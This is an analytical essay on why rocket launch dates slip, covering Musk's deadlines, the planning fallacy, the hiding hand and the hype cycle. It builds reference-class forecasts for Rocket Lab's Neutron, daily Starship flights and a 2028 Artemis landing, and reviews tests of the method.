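With four cases on each side, the match could easily be luck. It also depends on how the site sorted and dated the cases. The site counted Falcon Heavy's date as Musk's, though SpaceX also published it in a press release. Moving that case to the official side gives medians of 2.4 for Musk and 3.1 for official dates. Keeping the site's labels but measuring Starship from Musk's 2019 talk raises his median to about 3.5. The comparison also doesn't cover prospectuses, because its official dates came from other kinds of statements.

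The larger difference is in the targets the calculation leaves out. New Space Economy lists five that SpaceX abandoned, replaced or left overdue, all of them Musk's dates for Mars. SpaceX therefore delivered on four of his nine dates and on all four official ones. Several of the Mars entries are new dates for the same goal, but an investor should still ask whether a spoken date also appears in a contract or filing, because a date given only in speeches leaves more doubt about whether the thing will happen at all.

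The comparison shows that by 2026 SpaceX was able to state a more cautious view of its plans than its chief executive gave in public. It doesn't settle what Musk believes, because lawyers and finance staff help to write a prospectus, and they may doubt dates that he sincerely expects to meet.

### Do early promises do any good?

Musk admits that his dates are often wrong. "Punctuality is not my strong suit," he said in 2020, adding that he always comes through in the end, according to Westfield's *Here Are SpaceX’s Most Important Deadlines From Its S-1 Filing* (2026). But SpaceX cancelled the Red Dragon capsule and gave up on recovering Falcon 9's second stage. Still, his companies have delivered enough late products that many customers and investors accept the delays.

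In Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, Musk said he never sets goals he knows to be impossible, because they demotivate people, but that he has always been optimistic about time. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he aims for the most aggressive deadline he thinks has an even chance of being met.

In the New York Times count, Musk met 35% of the goals that the journalists could judge, not the half he claims. All eight of the flown hardware milestones in New Space Economy's comparison were late, which would happen once in 256 tries if each had an even chance of being on time. Some of those dates were official, and problems on one rocket can delay another, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, Musk's dates for new hardware clearly have much less than an even chance of being met. If he describes his method honestly, he is committing the planning fallacy.

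The defence of such dates is that they make people work faster. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin tested this in *Finishing on Time* (2010) by giving some people an early date as a starting point for their estimates, which led them to predict earlier finishing times. These people finished sooner on tasks they could complete in one sitting. On longer projects with several stages, the early predictions got them started sooner, but they finished no earlier.

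Developing a rocket is an extremely long project, so the experiment gives little support for using a distant launch date to speed it up. It better supports short deadlines for single jobs, such as welding a tank by Friday. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, found something similar when they paid students to proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found more errors and were late by fewer days than those who could hand everything in at the end.

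SpaceX's speed is the strongest evidence that ambitious deadlines make work go faster. Its new rockets usually flew much sooner after their announcement than other builders' did. Ansar and Flyvbjerg also report that Tesla's Nevada factory began earning revenue in less than a year, when a conventional approach would typically take five. But they give much of the credit to building in repeatable modules. SpaceX is also more willing than its rivals to lose test rockets, and it makes more of its own parts. Outsiders can't tell how much the deadlines contributed.

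Even if tight deadlines help, a company doesn't have to announce them. In 2014 NASA committed to launching SLS by November 2018, while its teams kept working towards December 2017. The rocket missed both dates by years, but a company can still use the same approach, setting an early date for staff and giving customers a later one. Motivating engineers therefore can't justify telling a satellite owner to expect a launch date that the company privately doubts.

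### Hirschman's hiding hand

A bolder defence is that some good projects would never start if people knew how hard they would be. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in 1967, after studying eleven development projects, and called it the principle of the hiding hand. In his account, planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve problems. They begin because they don't see the difficulties, and then find solutions they could not have foreseen.

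This works out well only if the unexpected benefits exceed the unexpected costs. Suppose a builder expects a rocket to cost $300 million and earn $400 million. If it costs $600 million and earns $900 million, the builder was better off not knowing the cost, because an accurate cost estimate alone would have stopped a profitable project. If it earns only $350 million at the same cost, the builder loses $250 million on a project that an accurate cost estimate would have stopped.

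Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested how common each outcome is in about 2,000 projects. Hirschman's pattern appeared in roughly a fifth of them. In the rest, planners were typically too optimistic about both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, also criticised Hirschman for drawing broad conclusions from a tiny sample, and argued that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have started.

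Flyvbjerg (2018) replied to critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, agreeing that Hirschman's pattern sometimes occurs but denying that it is typical. The dispute is partly about which benefits to count. A project can miss its own targets and still train engineers or create an industry, and a comparison of forecast and measured benefits may leave out those gains.

SpaceX's history could support either side. The company underestimated the work on Falcon Heavy, which arrived after Falcon 9 had taken much of its market. Falcon 9 was late too, but it went on to carry the Starlink network, a business SpaceX had not announced when it designed the rocket. Hirschman's principle will seem much more convincing to someone who remembers only Falcon 9 than to someone who also remembers Vector and Virgin Orbit.

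Hirschman's argument also concerns people who don't know the difficulties of their own projects, so it doesn't excuse a founder who knows them and hides them. When a rocket is late, the founder may still end up with a valuable company, while a customer who believed the date has a satellite in storage.

### How Gartner draws the hype cycle

Early promises are worth most when many people already expect a technology to succeed. The best-known model of how such expectations change is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, expectations climb after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off on a "plateau of productivity".

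Each year Gartner's analysts use their judgment, not a formula, to place dozens of technologies along this curve and estimate how many years each will take to reach the plateau. The chart plots expectations against time, with no units or dates on the axes. It uses the same curve for every technology, so it assumes the pattern and can't be evidence for it.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach*, pointed out that the curve mixes excitement, represented by its early hump, with the technology's growing maturity, represented by its later rise. They followed technologies through successive charts and found that many did not move along the curve as the model implies. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The Hype Cycle Model*, searched Gartner's records for complete cycles and again found inconsistencies. They suggested studying peaks and disappointments without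 assuming the rest of the curve.

Later counts also found that few technologies follow the whole hype cycle. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, the investor Michael Mullany (2016) counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technology. More than 50 appeared only once, and only a handful followed the curve even roughly as predicted. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

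The last figure matters most to an investor because the curve encourages people to buy during the trough and wait for the recovery. On The Economist's estimate, they would be disappointed more often than not. The estimate is rough because it depends on what counts as a trough and how long a recovery is allowed to take.

### How shared expectations commit people

*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helps explain hype by describing expectations as guesses about the future that also shape what people do. A claim that a market is coming helps a company raise money. Once several companies have raised money, suppliers and governments start planning for the market. Their plans look like evidence that the claim was right, so a company that stays out has to explain why.

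The satellite boom of the 1990s followed this course. Teledesic, Boeing and the American government's forecasters could each point to the others' plans, but all those plans depended on a few satellite companies finding customers. Agreement among investors, builders and official forecasters is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, and a forecaster should ask which of them checked demand independently.

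Support for a technology can also outlast the excitement about it. *What Happens After a Hype?* (Ruef and Markard, 2010) studied fuel cells for heating and powering buildings. Press attention and optimism collapsed in the early 2000s, but much of the development work continued because firms and governments still believed in the broader case for the technology. A fall in publicity is therefore weak evidence that engineers have stopped work.

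### The small-launch boom

Small rockets had their own boom around 2021. The consultancy BryceTech tracks investment in all space start-ups, including satellite companies and SpaceX, in its yearly *Start-Up Space* reports, so the table sets its totals beside events in small launch.

| Year | Investment in space start-ups | Small-launch companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $6 billion | Relativity raised $140 million; Vector went bankrupt |
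| 2020 | About $8 billion | Relativity raised $500 million |
| 2021 | About $15 billion | Astra, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit went public through SPACs; Relativity and ABL raised large private rounds |
| 2022 | About $8 billion | Astra dropped Rocket 3; none of these five raised money on the 2021 scale |

The five companies active in 2021 raised about $2.5 billion that year. Rocket Lab's merger brought in $777 million, Relativity raised $650 million, Astra about $500 million, ABL $370 million and Virgin Orbit $228 million. The number of projects in Niederstrasser's surveys then almost stopped growing, with only two more in 2022 than in 2021.

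In early 2021, during the boom, Astra told investors that it would be launching almost daily by 2025. Its small rocket reached orbit twice, in November 2021 and March 2022, before the company discontinued it.

The boom also made caution riskier. A start-up that promised an early date in 2021 could raise enough money for several years, while one that spent another year testing its engine before naming a realistic date would have reached investors after the SPAC market had collapsed. In the payoff example, this is like lowering the honest founder's chance of winning from 20% to almost nothing. Dates announced during a boom therefore probably deserve more doubt than others, though nobody seems to have measured whether they slip further.

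The curve fits what happened next quite well. Virgin Orbit and ABL left the launch business. Investment then returned, and Firefly raised $868 million when it went public in August 2025. By 2026, customers were struggling to find a launch.

The hype cycle curve would have been little use as a forecast. Someone looking at it in late 2021 might have expected a fall, but so might anyone who noticed that investment had doubled in a year. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and SPACs failed in many industries, which explains the timing better than anything specific to rockets. The curve also could not show how deep the fall would be or how long it would last. After the 1990s boom, large satellite fleets took well over a decade to return, and different companies built them.

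An industry's recovery also doesn't rescue the companies that fell with it. In 2021 investors could buy into Rocket Lab or Astra through SPACs that had first sold their shares at $10. Rocket Lab is still flying Electron and has filled Neutron's schedule into the 2030s. Astra merged every 15 of its shares into one, and in 2024 its founders bought the company back for 50 cents a share, or about three cents for each original $10 share.

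## Turning an announced date into a forecast

Whatever a founder's reasons for naming an early date, a satellite owner has to replace it with a forecast. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reference class, and the date from which to measure every project in it.
2. Apply the slip ratios in that class to the promised time, which gives a range of dates.
3. Estimate the chance that the builder drops the project.
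4. Remove the outcomes that the time already elapsed has ruled out.
5. Adjust for evidence about the hardware, counting each piece of news once.
6. State the result as probabilities for several dates, including never.

Neutron is a good first case because Rocket Lab has explained its delays in unusual detail.

### Neutron's dates so far

Rocket Lab moved Neutron's first launch from 2024 to mid-2025 and then to the second half of that year. In August 2025 it was still pushing for a launch by December, though its schedule had little margin, according to The Space Review. It then moved the date to 2026.

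On January 21, 2026, the first tank for Neutron's first stage burst during a test with pressurised water. Beck blamed carbon fibre that an outside company had laid by hand, according to News Wire. Rocket Lab switched to a machine that lays the fibre automatically, which let its engineers remove joints and thicken parts of the domes that cap the tank. This change helped to cause the next fault, because the voids that inspectors found in the forward dome had formed in the thicker parts.

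Rocket Lab told the US securities regulator on October 14 that Neutron's launch would move into 2027. By then its engineers had reproduced the defect, changed the process and made a sound rear dome. Nine days later the machine was laying up a new forward dome, and the second stage was in final checks before shipping to the launch site in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Rocket Lab Prints New Neutron Forward Dome as Stage 2 Prepares to Ship* (2026). Beck has declined to name a month because he doesn't want to have to take it back.

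### The reference class and the clock

The twelve rockets whose slips were measured earlier are a reasonable reference class for Neutron. Medium-sized commercial rockets would be more similar to it, but that class would have only two or three members. The forecaster should write down the class before calculating the forecast, because someone who has already seen the results could choose a class that gives the answer they want. Rocket Lab's admirers could pick Electron, which was 17 months late, and its critics could pick Falcon Heavy, which was 50 months late.

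The twelve slip ratios are measured from each rocket's first public announcement, so Neutron's promised time must be too. That makes it the 45 months from March 2021 to December 2024. Measuring from October 2026 instead would leave 14 months to the end of 2027, and multiplying those by the median ratio of 1.9 gives January 2029. This alternative is reasonable, since revised dates for Falcon 9, New Glenn and SLS also slipped by about the same ratio, but three rockets are too few to build a distribution on.

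### From slip ratios to dates

Multiplying 45 months by each of the twelve ratios gives twelve possible dates for Neutron's first flight. Five of them show the spread:

| Place in the class | Slip ratio | Months from announcement | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest (Ariane 5) | 1.06 | 48 | March 2025 |
| Third (Ariane 6) | 1.56 | 70 | January 2027 |
| Median | 1.86 | 83 | Early 2028 |
| Tenth (Falcon Heavy) | 2.56 | 115 | October 2030 |
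| Slowest (Starship) | 7.17 | 322 | January 2048 |

The last row is absurd because its ratio was inflated by a six-month promise and doesn't apply to a rocket promised in four years. Adding the twelve slips to December 2024, instead of multiplying, gives a median of March 2028 and a latest date of November 2029. The two methods give similar medians but very different latest dates, so a forecaster should use both and distrust any conclusion that depends on only one.

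New Space Economy fitted a rule to eight SpaceX milestones, estimating the actual time as about twice the promised time plus 1.1 years. For Neutron, the rule gives September 2029. That is probably too late, since SpaceX's ratios of actual to promised time are higher than other builders'.

### The chance that the builder drops the project

All twelve rockets in the class flew, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that a project is dropped. SpaceX delivered all eight pieces of hardware that New Space Economy counted as committed, but a true drop rate as high as 31% would still produce that record one time in twenty. Hindsight may also have influenced the count, because it is easy to see which projects were serious once they have flown.

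A small rocket that a start-up has just announced has about a 90% chance of never reaching orbit, which matters more than any delay. Neutron is in a much stronger position because Rocket Lab already flies Electron, has sold 16 Neutron missions and is building the second and third vehicles. This forecast assumes a 5% chance that Neutron never flies.

### Allowing for time already elapsed

Let *S*(*t*) be the share of projects still unflown *t* months after their announcement. For a project that is still unflown at *t*, the chance of waiting more than *s* further months is

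*S*(*t* + *s*) / *S*(*t*).

By December 2026 Neutron had gone 69 months without flying, 1.53 times the promised 45. Ten of the twelve rockets were still unflown at that ratio, so *S*(69) is 10/12. The end of 2027 is month 81, a ratio of 1.8, at which six were unflown, so *S*(81) is 6/12. Dividing 6/12 by 10/12 gives a 60% chance that Neutron will still be unflown at the end of 2027, and so a 40% chance that it will have flown. Without the division, the forecast would still assign probability to dates that have already passed. A forecaster in March 2021 would have put the chance of a flight by the end of 2027 at 50%.

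The 40% is four rockets out of ten, so the true share could be from about 12% to 74%. Adding slips instead of multiplying gives an estimate of 30%.

The longer a rocket goes without flying, the more likely it is that it never will, because rockets that will never fly stay in the pool of unflown rockets while others leave it. For Neutron, this raises the assumed chance of never flying from 5% to 6%. If a project started with a 20% chance of never flying, and half of the projects that eventually fly would have done so by now, that chance rises to 33%.

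An overdue project's expected remaining wait can grow for a similar reason. In an invented example, 100 rockets are overdue. Eighty are sound, and each has a 50% chance of flying in any given year. The other twenty have serious problems, and each has a 10% chance.

| Years overdue | Sound rockets still waiting | Troubled rockets still waiting | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 3.6 years |
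| 2 | 20 | 16 | 5.6 years |
| 4 | 5 | 13 | 7.8 years |

A rocket that is still waiting after four years is probably a troubled one, because the sound ones have already launched, not because any rocket's prospects have changed. An outsider who can't tell the two kinds apart should forecast a longer remaining wait as time passes, even while the builder insists that the launch is getting closer.

Waiting doesn't always have this effect. For a rocket promised in four years, the record of twelve rockets gives a median of 41 months still to go at the deadline. Six years after the promise, the median falls to 22 months, because most builders were nearly done by then. After eight years it rises to 61, but that figure is based on only the four slowest rockets by ratio, all from SpaceX. Measuring delays by slips instead of ratios shows no such rise. The record is too small to show when the wait starts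 to lengthen, so an old date should widen the forecast more than it moves its middle.

### Counting hardware evidence once

Evidence about the rocket itself changes the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. To update the odds, the forecaster estimates how many times as likely the evidence would be if the rocket were going to fly by the date as if it weren't, and multiplies the odds by that number.

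The most common mistake is counting the same bad news twice. The previous step already allowed for Neutron being two years late, and its dome defect and new dates are how it came to be that late. Most of the ten rockets in the comparison had also had burst tanks, late engines or similar problems by the same stage. Halving Neutron's odds because of the defect would count it again and cut the chance from 40% to 25%. New Space Economy advises more suspicion of a milestone each time its builder restates the date, and Neutron is on at least its fourth, but halving the odds again for that would repeat the mistake and leave 14%.

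Only news that is better or worse than usual for a rocket this late should move the forecast. For Neutron, the unusual news is mostly good. The second stage is nearly ready to ship, Beck has traced the defect to a cause, and later vehicles are under construction, but no first-stage tank has passed its pressure test yet. The forecast below assumes that this mixture of news is twice as likely for a rocket that will fly by the end of 2027 as for one that won't. For the end of 2028 and later, it uses a ratio of four, because a builder with most of a rocket finished seldom needs two more years. The news doesn't change the forecast for mid-2027, because Beck's plan has the first stage in testing until as late as March.

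### Stating the whole distribution

| Neutron's first flight | Outside view | Adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2027 | 9% | 9% |
| By December 2027 | 38% | 55% |
| By December 2028 | 56% | 84% |
| By December 2029 | 66% | 88% |
| Later or never | 34% | 12% |

Neutron is therefore slightly more likely than not to meet Rocket Lab's date of 2027. The forecast should also include the one-in-six chance that customers are still waiting at the end of 2028, because they need it to decide whether to pay for a backup. Customers who need a working rocket should also allow for a failed first flight. Builders with an earlier success failed on the first flight of 29% of their new designs, so the chance that Neutron reaches orbit on its first flight by the end of 2027 is about 39%.

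The next event that should change the estimate is the pressure and cold testing of the assembled first stage, which Beck expects in the first quarter of 2027. A forecaster should decide beforehand how much to change it, because the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one. Suppose the stage has a 60% chance of passing by the end of March, and a pass would raise the chance of a 2027 launch from 55% to 75%. Then a failure or a delay has to lower it to 25%, since 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25 = 55. A forecaster who would go up to 75% after a pass but only down to 50% after a failure or a delay should already be above 55%.

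### One Starship flight a day by August 2027

Musk's August 2026 forecast of daily Starship flights can be restated in checkable form as 28 launches within a single four-week period ending by August 31, 2027.

Slip ratios describe how long a first event takes, so they are the wrong tool for forecasting a flight rate, which has to grow. The Shuttle, Astra's rocket and Vulcan all fell far short of the high flight rates their builders promised. Falcon 9's growth is a more useful comparison because the same company achieved it and it is the fastest on record.

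Starship flew twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025 and four times in 2026 up to mid-November. The last two flights were 46 days apart, a pace of eight a year. Reaching 365 a year from that pace would take five and a half doublings.

| Assumed growth from eight flights a year | Yearly pace in August 2027 | Daily flights reached |
|---|---|---|
| As Falcon grew from 2020 to 2025, doubling every 22 months | 11 | Late 2036 |
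| Doubling every year | 13 | Mid-2032 |
| Doubling every six months | 23 | August 2029 |
| Musk's forecast, doubling every seven or eight weeks | 365 | August 2027 |

Falcon's launch rate has never kept doubling every year, let alone every six months. Even in its best year, 15 years after its debut, Falcon 9 averaged less than one launch every two days. The outside view is therefore one or two Starship flights in August 2027, and the chance of daily flights is well below 1%.

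The hardware evidence since Musk spoke is encouraging, but it applies to later years. SpaceX recovered a ship intact from orbit for the first time when the tower caught it on Flight 15, so the company doesn't yet know how much work a ship needs before it can fly again. Until ships fly repeatedly, launching daily would require building a new ship every day.

An adjusted forecast, based as much on judgement as on the table, gives a 20% chance of no Starship flights in August 2027, 55% for one or two, 22% for three to six and 3% for more than six. The chance of a first month of daily flights is perhaps 5% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2035. The remaining 70% covers later dates and the real possibility that nobody ever needs that many launches.

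The next event to watch is the second flight of a recovered ship, especially how many days SpaceX needs to prepare the ship. A two-week turnaround would justify raising the 2030 figure severalfold but would hardly change the forecast for August 2027.

### A crewed Moon landing in 2028

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 under its Artemis programme. In November 2021 the agency's inspector general, its internal auditor, reported a target of late 2024, which had replaced an original plan for 2028 (*NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions*, 2021). A 2028 landing would be on time under the original plan but four years late under the 2024 target. An executive order of December 2025 told NASA to prioritise a 2028 landing, as Scientific American reported.

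In February 2026 NASA changed the sequence of Artemis missions. Artemis III, which was going to be the first landing, became a test in Earth orbit planned for 2027. Artemis IV is to make the first landing in early 2028, and Artemis V the second late that year. SpaceX is building a lander from Starship, and Blue Origin is building one called Blue Moon.

GAO made an earlier outside-view forecast with data up to September 2023, when NASA still expected to launch the lander in 2025. It calculated that the landing would probably happen in early 2027 if development took as long as the average major NASA project. That estimate was much more accurate than NASA's date but still too early. Most of the projects in GAO's average carried no crew, and GAO warned that human spaceflight is more complex.

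The choice of class and clock matters far more here than it did for Neutron:

| Clock starts | Reference class | Median forecast | Chance of landing by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's contract in 2021, for late 2024 | The nine rockets of the twelve with higher slip ratios than the lander already has | May 2028 | 67% |
| SpaceX's contract in 2021, for late 2024 | Crew Dragon and Starliner | August 2029 (midpoint) | One case of two |
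| New plan in February 2026, for early 2028 | All twelve rockets | December 2029 | 8% |

The 67% is too generous, because the rockets only had to leave the pad, whereas the lander has to launch, refuel, land and take off again. The two crew capsules are a closer comparison, since NASA bought them under similar fixed-price contracts, but their slip ratios of 1.7 and 3.0 put the landing anywhere from 2027 to 2031. The new plan is the best starting point because NASA redrew the whole sequence and revised dates have slipped about as much as first ones. NASA's small robotic Moon landers have slipped by a smaller ratio. The average time from contract to launch had grown from a planned 30 months to 44 by June 2024, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*.

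A Starship reaches low orbit with too little propellant left to go to the Moon, so SpaceX plans to refuel the lander from an orbiting depot filled by a series of tanker flights. The inspector general's report of March 2026 found the lander at least two years late, according to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. The planned date for a test transfer of propellant between two Starships had slipped from March 2025 to March 2026, and SpaceX had still not done the test by Flight 15 in November.

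The schedule in that report allowed 15 months from the transfer test to a lander ready for a crew. Assuming SpaceX does the test in March 2027, the lander would be ready in June 2028 on that schedule, or in July 2029 if the work takes the usual 1.9 times as long.

**Tanker flights.** Nobody outside SpaceX knows how many the lander needs. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives an estimate of 10 to 20. In November 2026 the number was still unknown, and SpaceX now intends to refuel in two separate orbits, according to Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*. The difference matters for both the calendar and the risk:

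| Tankers | Time at one every six days, as planned | Time at the recent gap of 46 days | All succeed, if each has a 95% chance | All succeed, if each has a 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 days | 14 months | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 114 days | 29 months | 36% | 67% |

SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, but a failure that grounded Starship for months would leave the propellant in orbit boiling away. The plan in the inspector general's report starts the tanker flights more than 200 days before the crew leaves, so a crew launching on the last day of 2028 would need the first tanker by mid-June. SpaceX would have to reach about 60 Starship flights a year by then, eight times its recent pace. The uncrewed practice landing won't fully test these tanker flights because its lighter lander needs fewer of them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*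 (2026).

On Artemis III, astronauts in NASA's Orion capsule are to spend about two days docked to a Blue Moon test vehicle and then about one day on checks with a Starship, according to MeriTalk. The plan requires three rockets from three builders to launch in the right order. One of them, New Glenn, was still out of service in the autumn of 2026.

**The choice of lander.** CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported in October that NASA won't choose a lander until testing makes one the obvious choice. Keeping both improves the odds, but by less than it seems, because both landers must refuel in orbit with very cold propellants and both companies are struggling with the technique. Blue Moon faces other obstacles too. In August 2025, nearly half of the action items from a design review held more than a year earlier were still open. Blue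 Origin's milestones also include the first flight of a larger New Glenn and a pad to launch it from, according to Creech's *NASA's Human Landing System*.

Multiplying the conditions gives a forecast, provided that each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met. All of these are assumptions:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| NASA flies the docking test by spring 2028 and finds nothing that takes long to fix | 70% |
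| At least one lander refuels in orbit and lands without a crew by mid-2028 (Starship 30%, Blue Moon 20%) | 44% |
| Its builder has a second lander fuelled and ready for a crew before the end of the year | 60% |
| The SLS rocket, Orion and the spacesuits are ready, and the landing succeeds | 75% |
| All of them | 14% |

The 44% is somewhat too high because the calculation treats the two landers as independent. Payload's *NASA's 2028 Moon Landing Has a Spacesuit Problem* reports that the inspector general also found elevated schedule risk in the spacesuits, so they belong in the chain. Long chains can also make a forecast too low, because listing enough conditions can make anything look impossible, and NASA can waive or reorder some of them to meet a date.

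| First crewed landing | Outside view | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2028 | 8% | 15% |
| By December 2029 | 45% | 45% |
| By December 2030 | 68% | 65% |
| Later | 22% | 25% |
| Programme dropped (assumed) | 10% | 10% |

The outside view here uses the February 2026 clock. The adjustment raises the 2028 figure because two companies are competing to supply the lander and SpaceX has already worked on its version for years. The figure stays low because a transfer test planned for early 2025 has not yet happened.

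That test is the next event that should change the estimate. If SpaceX has an even chance of transferring propellant between two Starships by the end of June 2027, and a success would raise the 2028 estimate from 15% to about 25%, a miss should lower it to about 5%. New Glenn's return to flight matters less on its own, but another long grounding would leave NASA depending on Starship.

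## Testing whether the correction works, in launch and elsewhere

The forecast for Neutron assumes that new rockets will be about as late as earlier ones were. Correcting an estimate this way is called *reference class forecasting*. Most tests of it come from road and building projects, and most measure cost, not time.

### Tests on roads and buildings

In 2003 the British Treasury told planners to add a markup to their cost estimates, based on how far similar projects had overrun. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large transport projects approved after that. They overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects.

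That comparison overstates the evidence for the method, because the earlier review covered public projects in general and builders may have improved for other reasons. Park therefore added 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method.

| | Britain, with the markup | United States, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Share planners wanted within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share within budget | 62% | 53% |
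| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Range | 58% under to 176% over | 33% under to 127% over |

If every British budget had an even chance of holding, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of at least 24 of the 39 holding, so the British figure is consistent with good calibration. Luck would have well under a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing the American shortfall. But the British results were spread at least as widely as the American ones. The markup therefore shifted the middle of the forecasts but did not make individual projects easier to predict. Park also counted only completed projects, and only cost growth after the design was finished.

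Evidence on schedules is thinner. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, grouped 52 real projects by features that project managers thought made projects alike, then corrected the forecasts using past errors in each group. In their preliminary results, time forecasts improved by 4.3 percentage points on average and cost forecasts by 2.6. The gain in time forecasts grew from 2.2 points with one shared feature to 6.9 with five, then fell slightly with six. When they enlarged the correction to allow for the spread within each group, time forecasts became 6.4 points worse than with no correction, probably because they were now too late.

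The correction helps more when the original estimates were worse. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favourable results. One exception was a study of 110 transport projects in Iceland, where the road agency's estimates were already good enough that the method added little. New rockets have taken nearly twice as long as promised, so their forecasts have much more room for improvement.

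The method also seems to work best early in a project. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, the method gave the best cost forecasts before design, while ordinary statistical models did better once detailed designs existed. Rockets may be different, since their revised launch dates have slipped about as much as their first ones.

Comparisons of reference class forecasting with other methods are less decisive. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it forecast time and cost better than two standard techniques, but they tested it on a single construction project. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, studied 52 Australian road projects whose planners had combined it with a fixed allowance. The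 combination did better than a fixed allowance alone. Estimating the risk of each component separately looked more accurate still, but only on a small sample of water projects.

An accurate correction can also lead to bad decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues report a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Correcting the cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that paid off, and the portfolio would have done no better.

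### Testing it on rockets

A forecaster with few past projects may want to test the correction on those same projects. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) did this with 18 road projects in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*. They left out one project, used the other 17 to calculate a markup that should be enough half the time, and checked whether it would have covered the omitted project. They repeated this for every project, and the markup was enough in nine of the 18 cases.

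Any 18 different numbers would give this apparently perfect calibration. When one project is left out, the median overrun of the other 17 is always larger than its overrun if it is among the nine smallest, and always smaller if it is among the nine largest. The markup meant to be enough 80% of the time covered 14 of the 18 projects, which was almost as predictable.

A test of the correction has to forecast later projects from earlier ones, and the table of twelve rockets allows a small test of this kind. When SpaceX announced Falcon Heavy in April 2011, only Ariane 5, Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 had flown. Their median slip ratio was 2.1 and their median slip was 27 months. Both medians were unchanged in 2019, when Musk gave a date for Starship. A forecaster could therefore have corrected all nine later promises either by multiplying the promised time by 2.1 or by adding 27 months.

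The next table shows how many months after each forecast the rocket flew. A minus sign means that it flew before the forecast date.

| Rocket | Builder's date | Multiplying by 2.1 | Adding 27 months | Average of the two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy | 50 | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| SLS | 59 | −24 | 32 | 4 |
| LauncherOne | 41 | −18 | 14 | −2 |
| Electron | 17 | −2 | −10 | −6 |
| Vulcan | 49 | −23 | 22 | −1 |
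| Ariane 6 | 43 | −43 | 16 | −13 |
| H3 | 27 | −45 | 0 | −23 |
| New Glenn | 49 | −10 | 22 | 6 |
| Starship | 37 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Average size of error | 41 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

Both corrections were much more accurate than the builders' dates. Multiplying the promised time gave forecasts that were far too late for rockets with long promised times, such as Ariane 6 and H3, and too early for Starship, whose promised time was very short. Vazquez notes that forecasters usually divide a project's delay by its planned duration, but knows of no argument for doing so. For rockets promised five or more years ahead, adding months seems safer.

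Averaging the two corrections did best, but nobody chose that rule in 2011, and a good rule is easy to find once the outcomes are known. The class was also so small that including Atlas V and Delta IV, which were flying by 2011, would have cut the added slip to 23 months and raised its average error from 17 months to 20. The test covers only rockets that eventually flew, so it can't show whether the correction helps with ventures like Vector.

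### Choosing the class, and planners who know the markup

The most common criticism, which also arose with Neutron, is that forecasters can choose the answer by choosing the reference class. For a SpaceX rocket promised in four years, SpaceX's own median ratio gives about 13 years and the other builders' gives seven, and either choice is defensible. One remedy, which Cantarelli and colleagues describe as a promising variant, is to keep the broad class but give more weight to the most similar cases. Forecasters still have to judge similarity, so they should also publish the result for the rival class.

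Old projects may also stop resembling new ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out Hong Kong projects started before 1993, because the government changed its estimating procedure that year and its forecasts improved. They also quote a British transport official who said in 2012 that the markups had become too high for how projects were turning out. Anyone who uses the same reference class for years should drop its oldest projects or give them less weight.

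Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, says the method does not apply where designs are radically different from earlier ones. This is a reasonable warning about exact percentages, but nearly every rocket builder thinks its design is unlike the others, and the twelve rockets all flew late despite using very different engines, materials and factories. It is therefore better to widen the forecast range for a radical design than to go back to the builder's date.

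The hardest objection is that planners who know the markup can lower their estimates to cancel it, as a builder might halve a schedule that customers will double. Park notes that the method's two leading advocates disagree about this. Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little where the errors were political. Kahneman told Park that it should also work on deliberate errors because it relies directly on past results, as long as an independent body does the checking.

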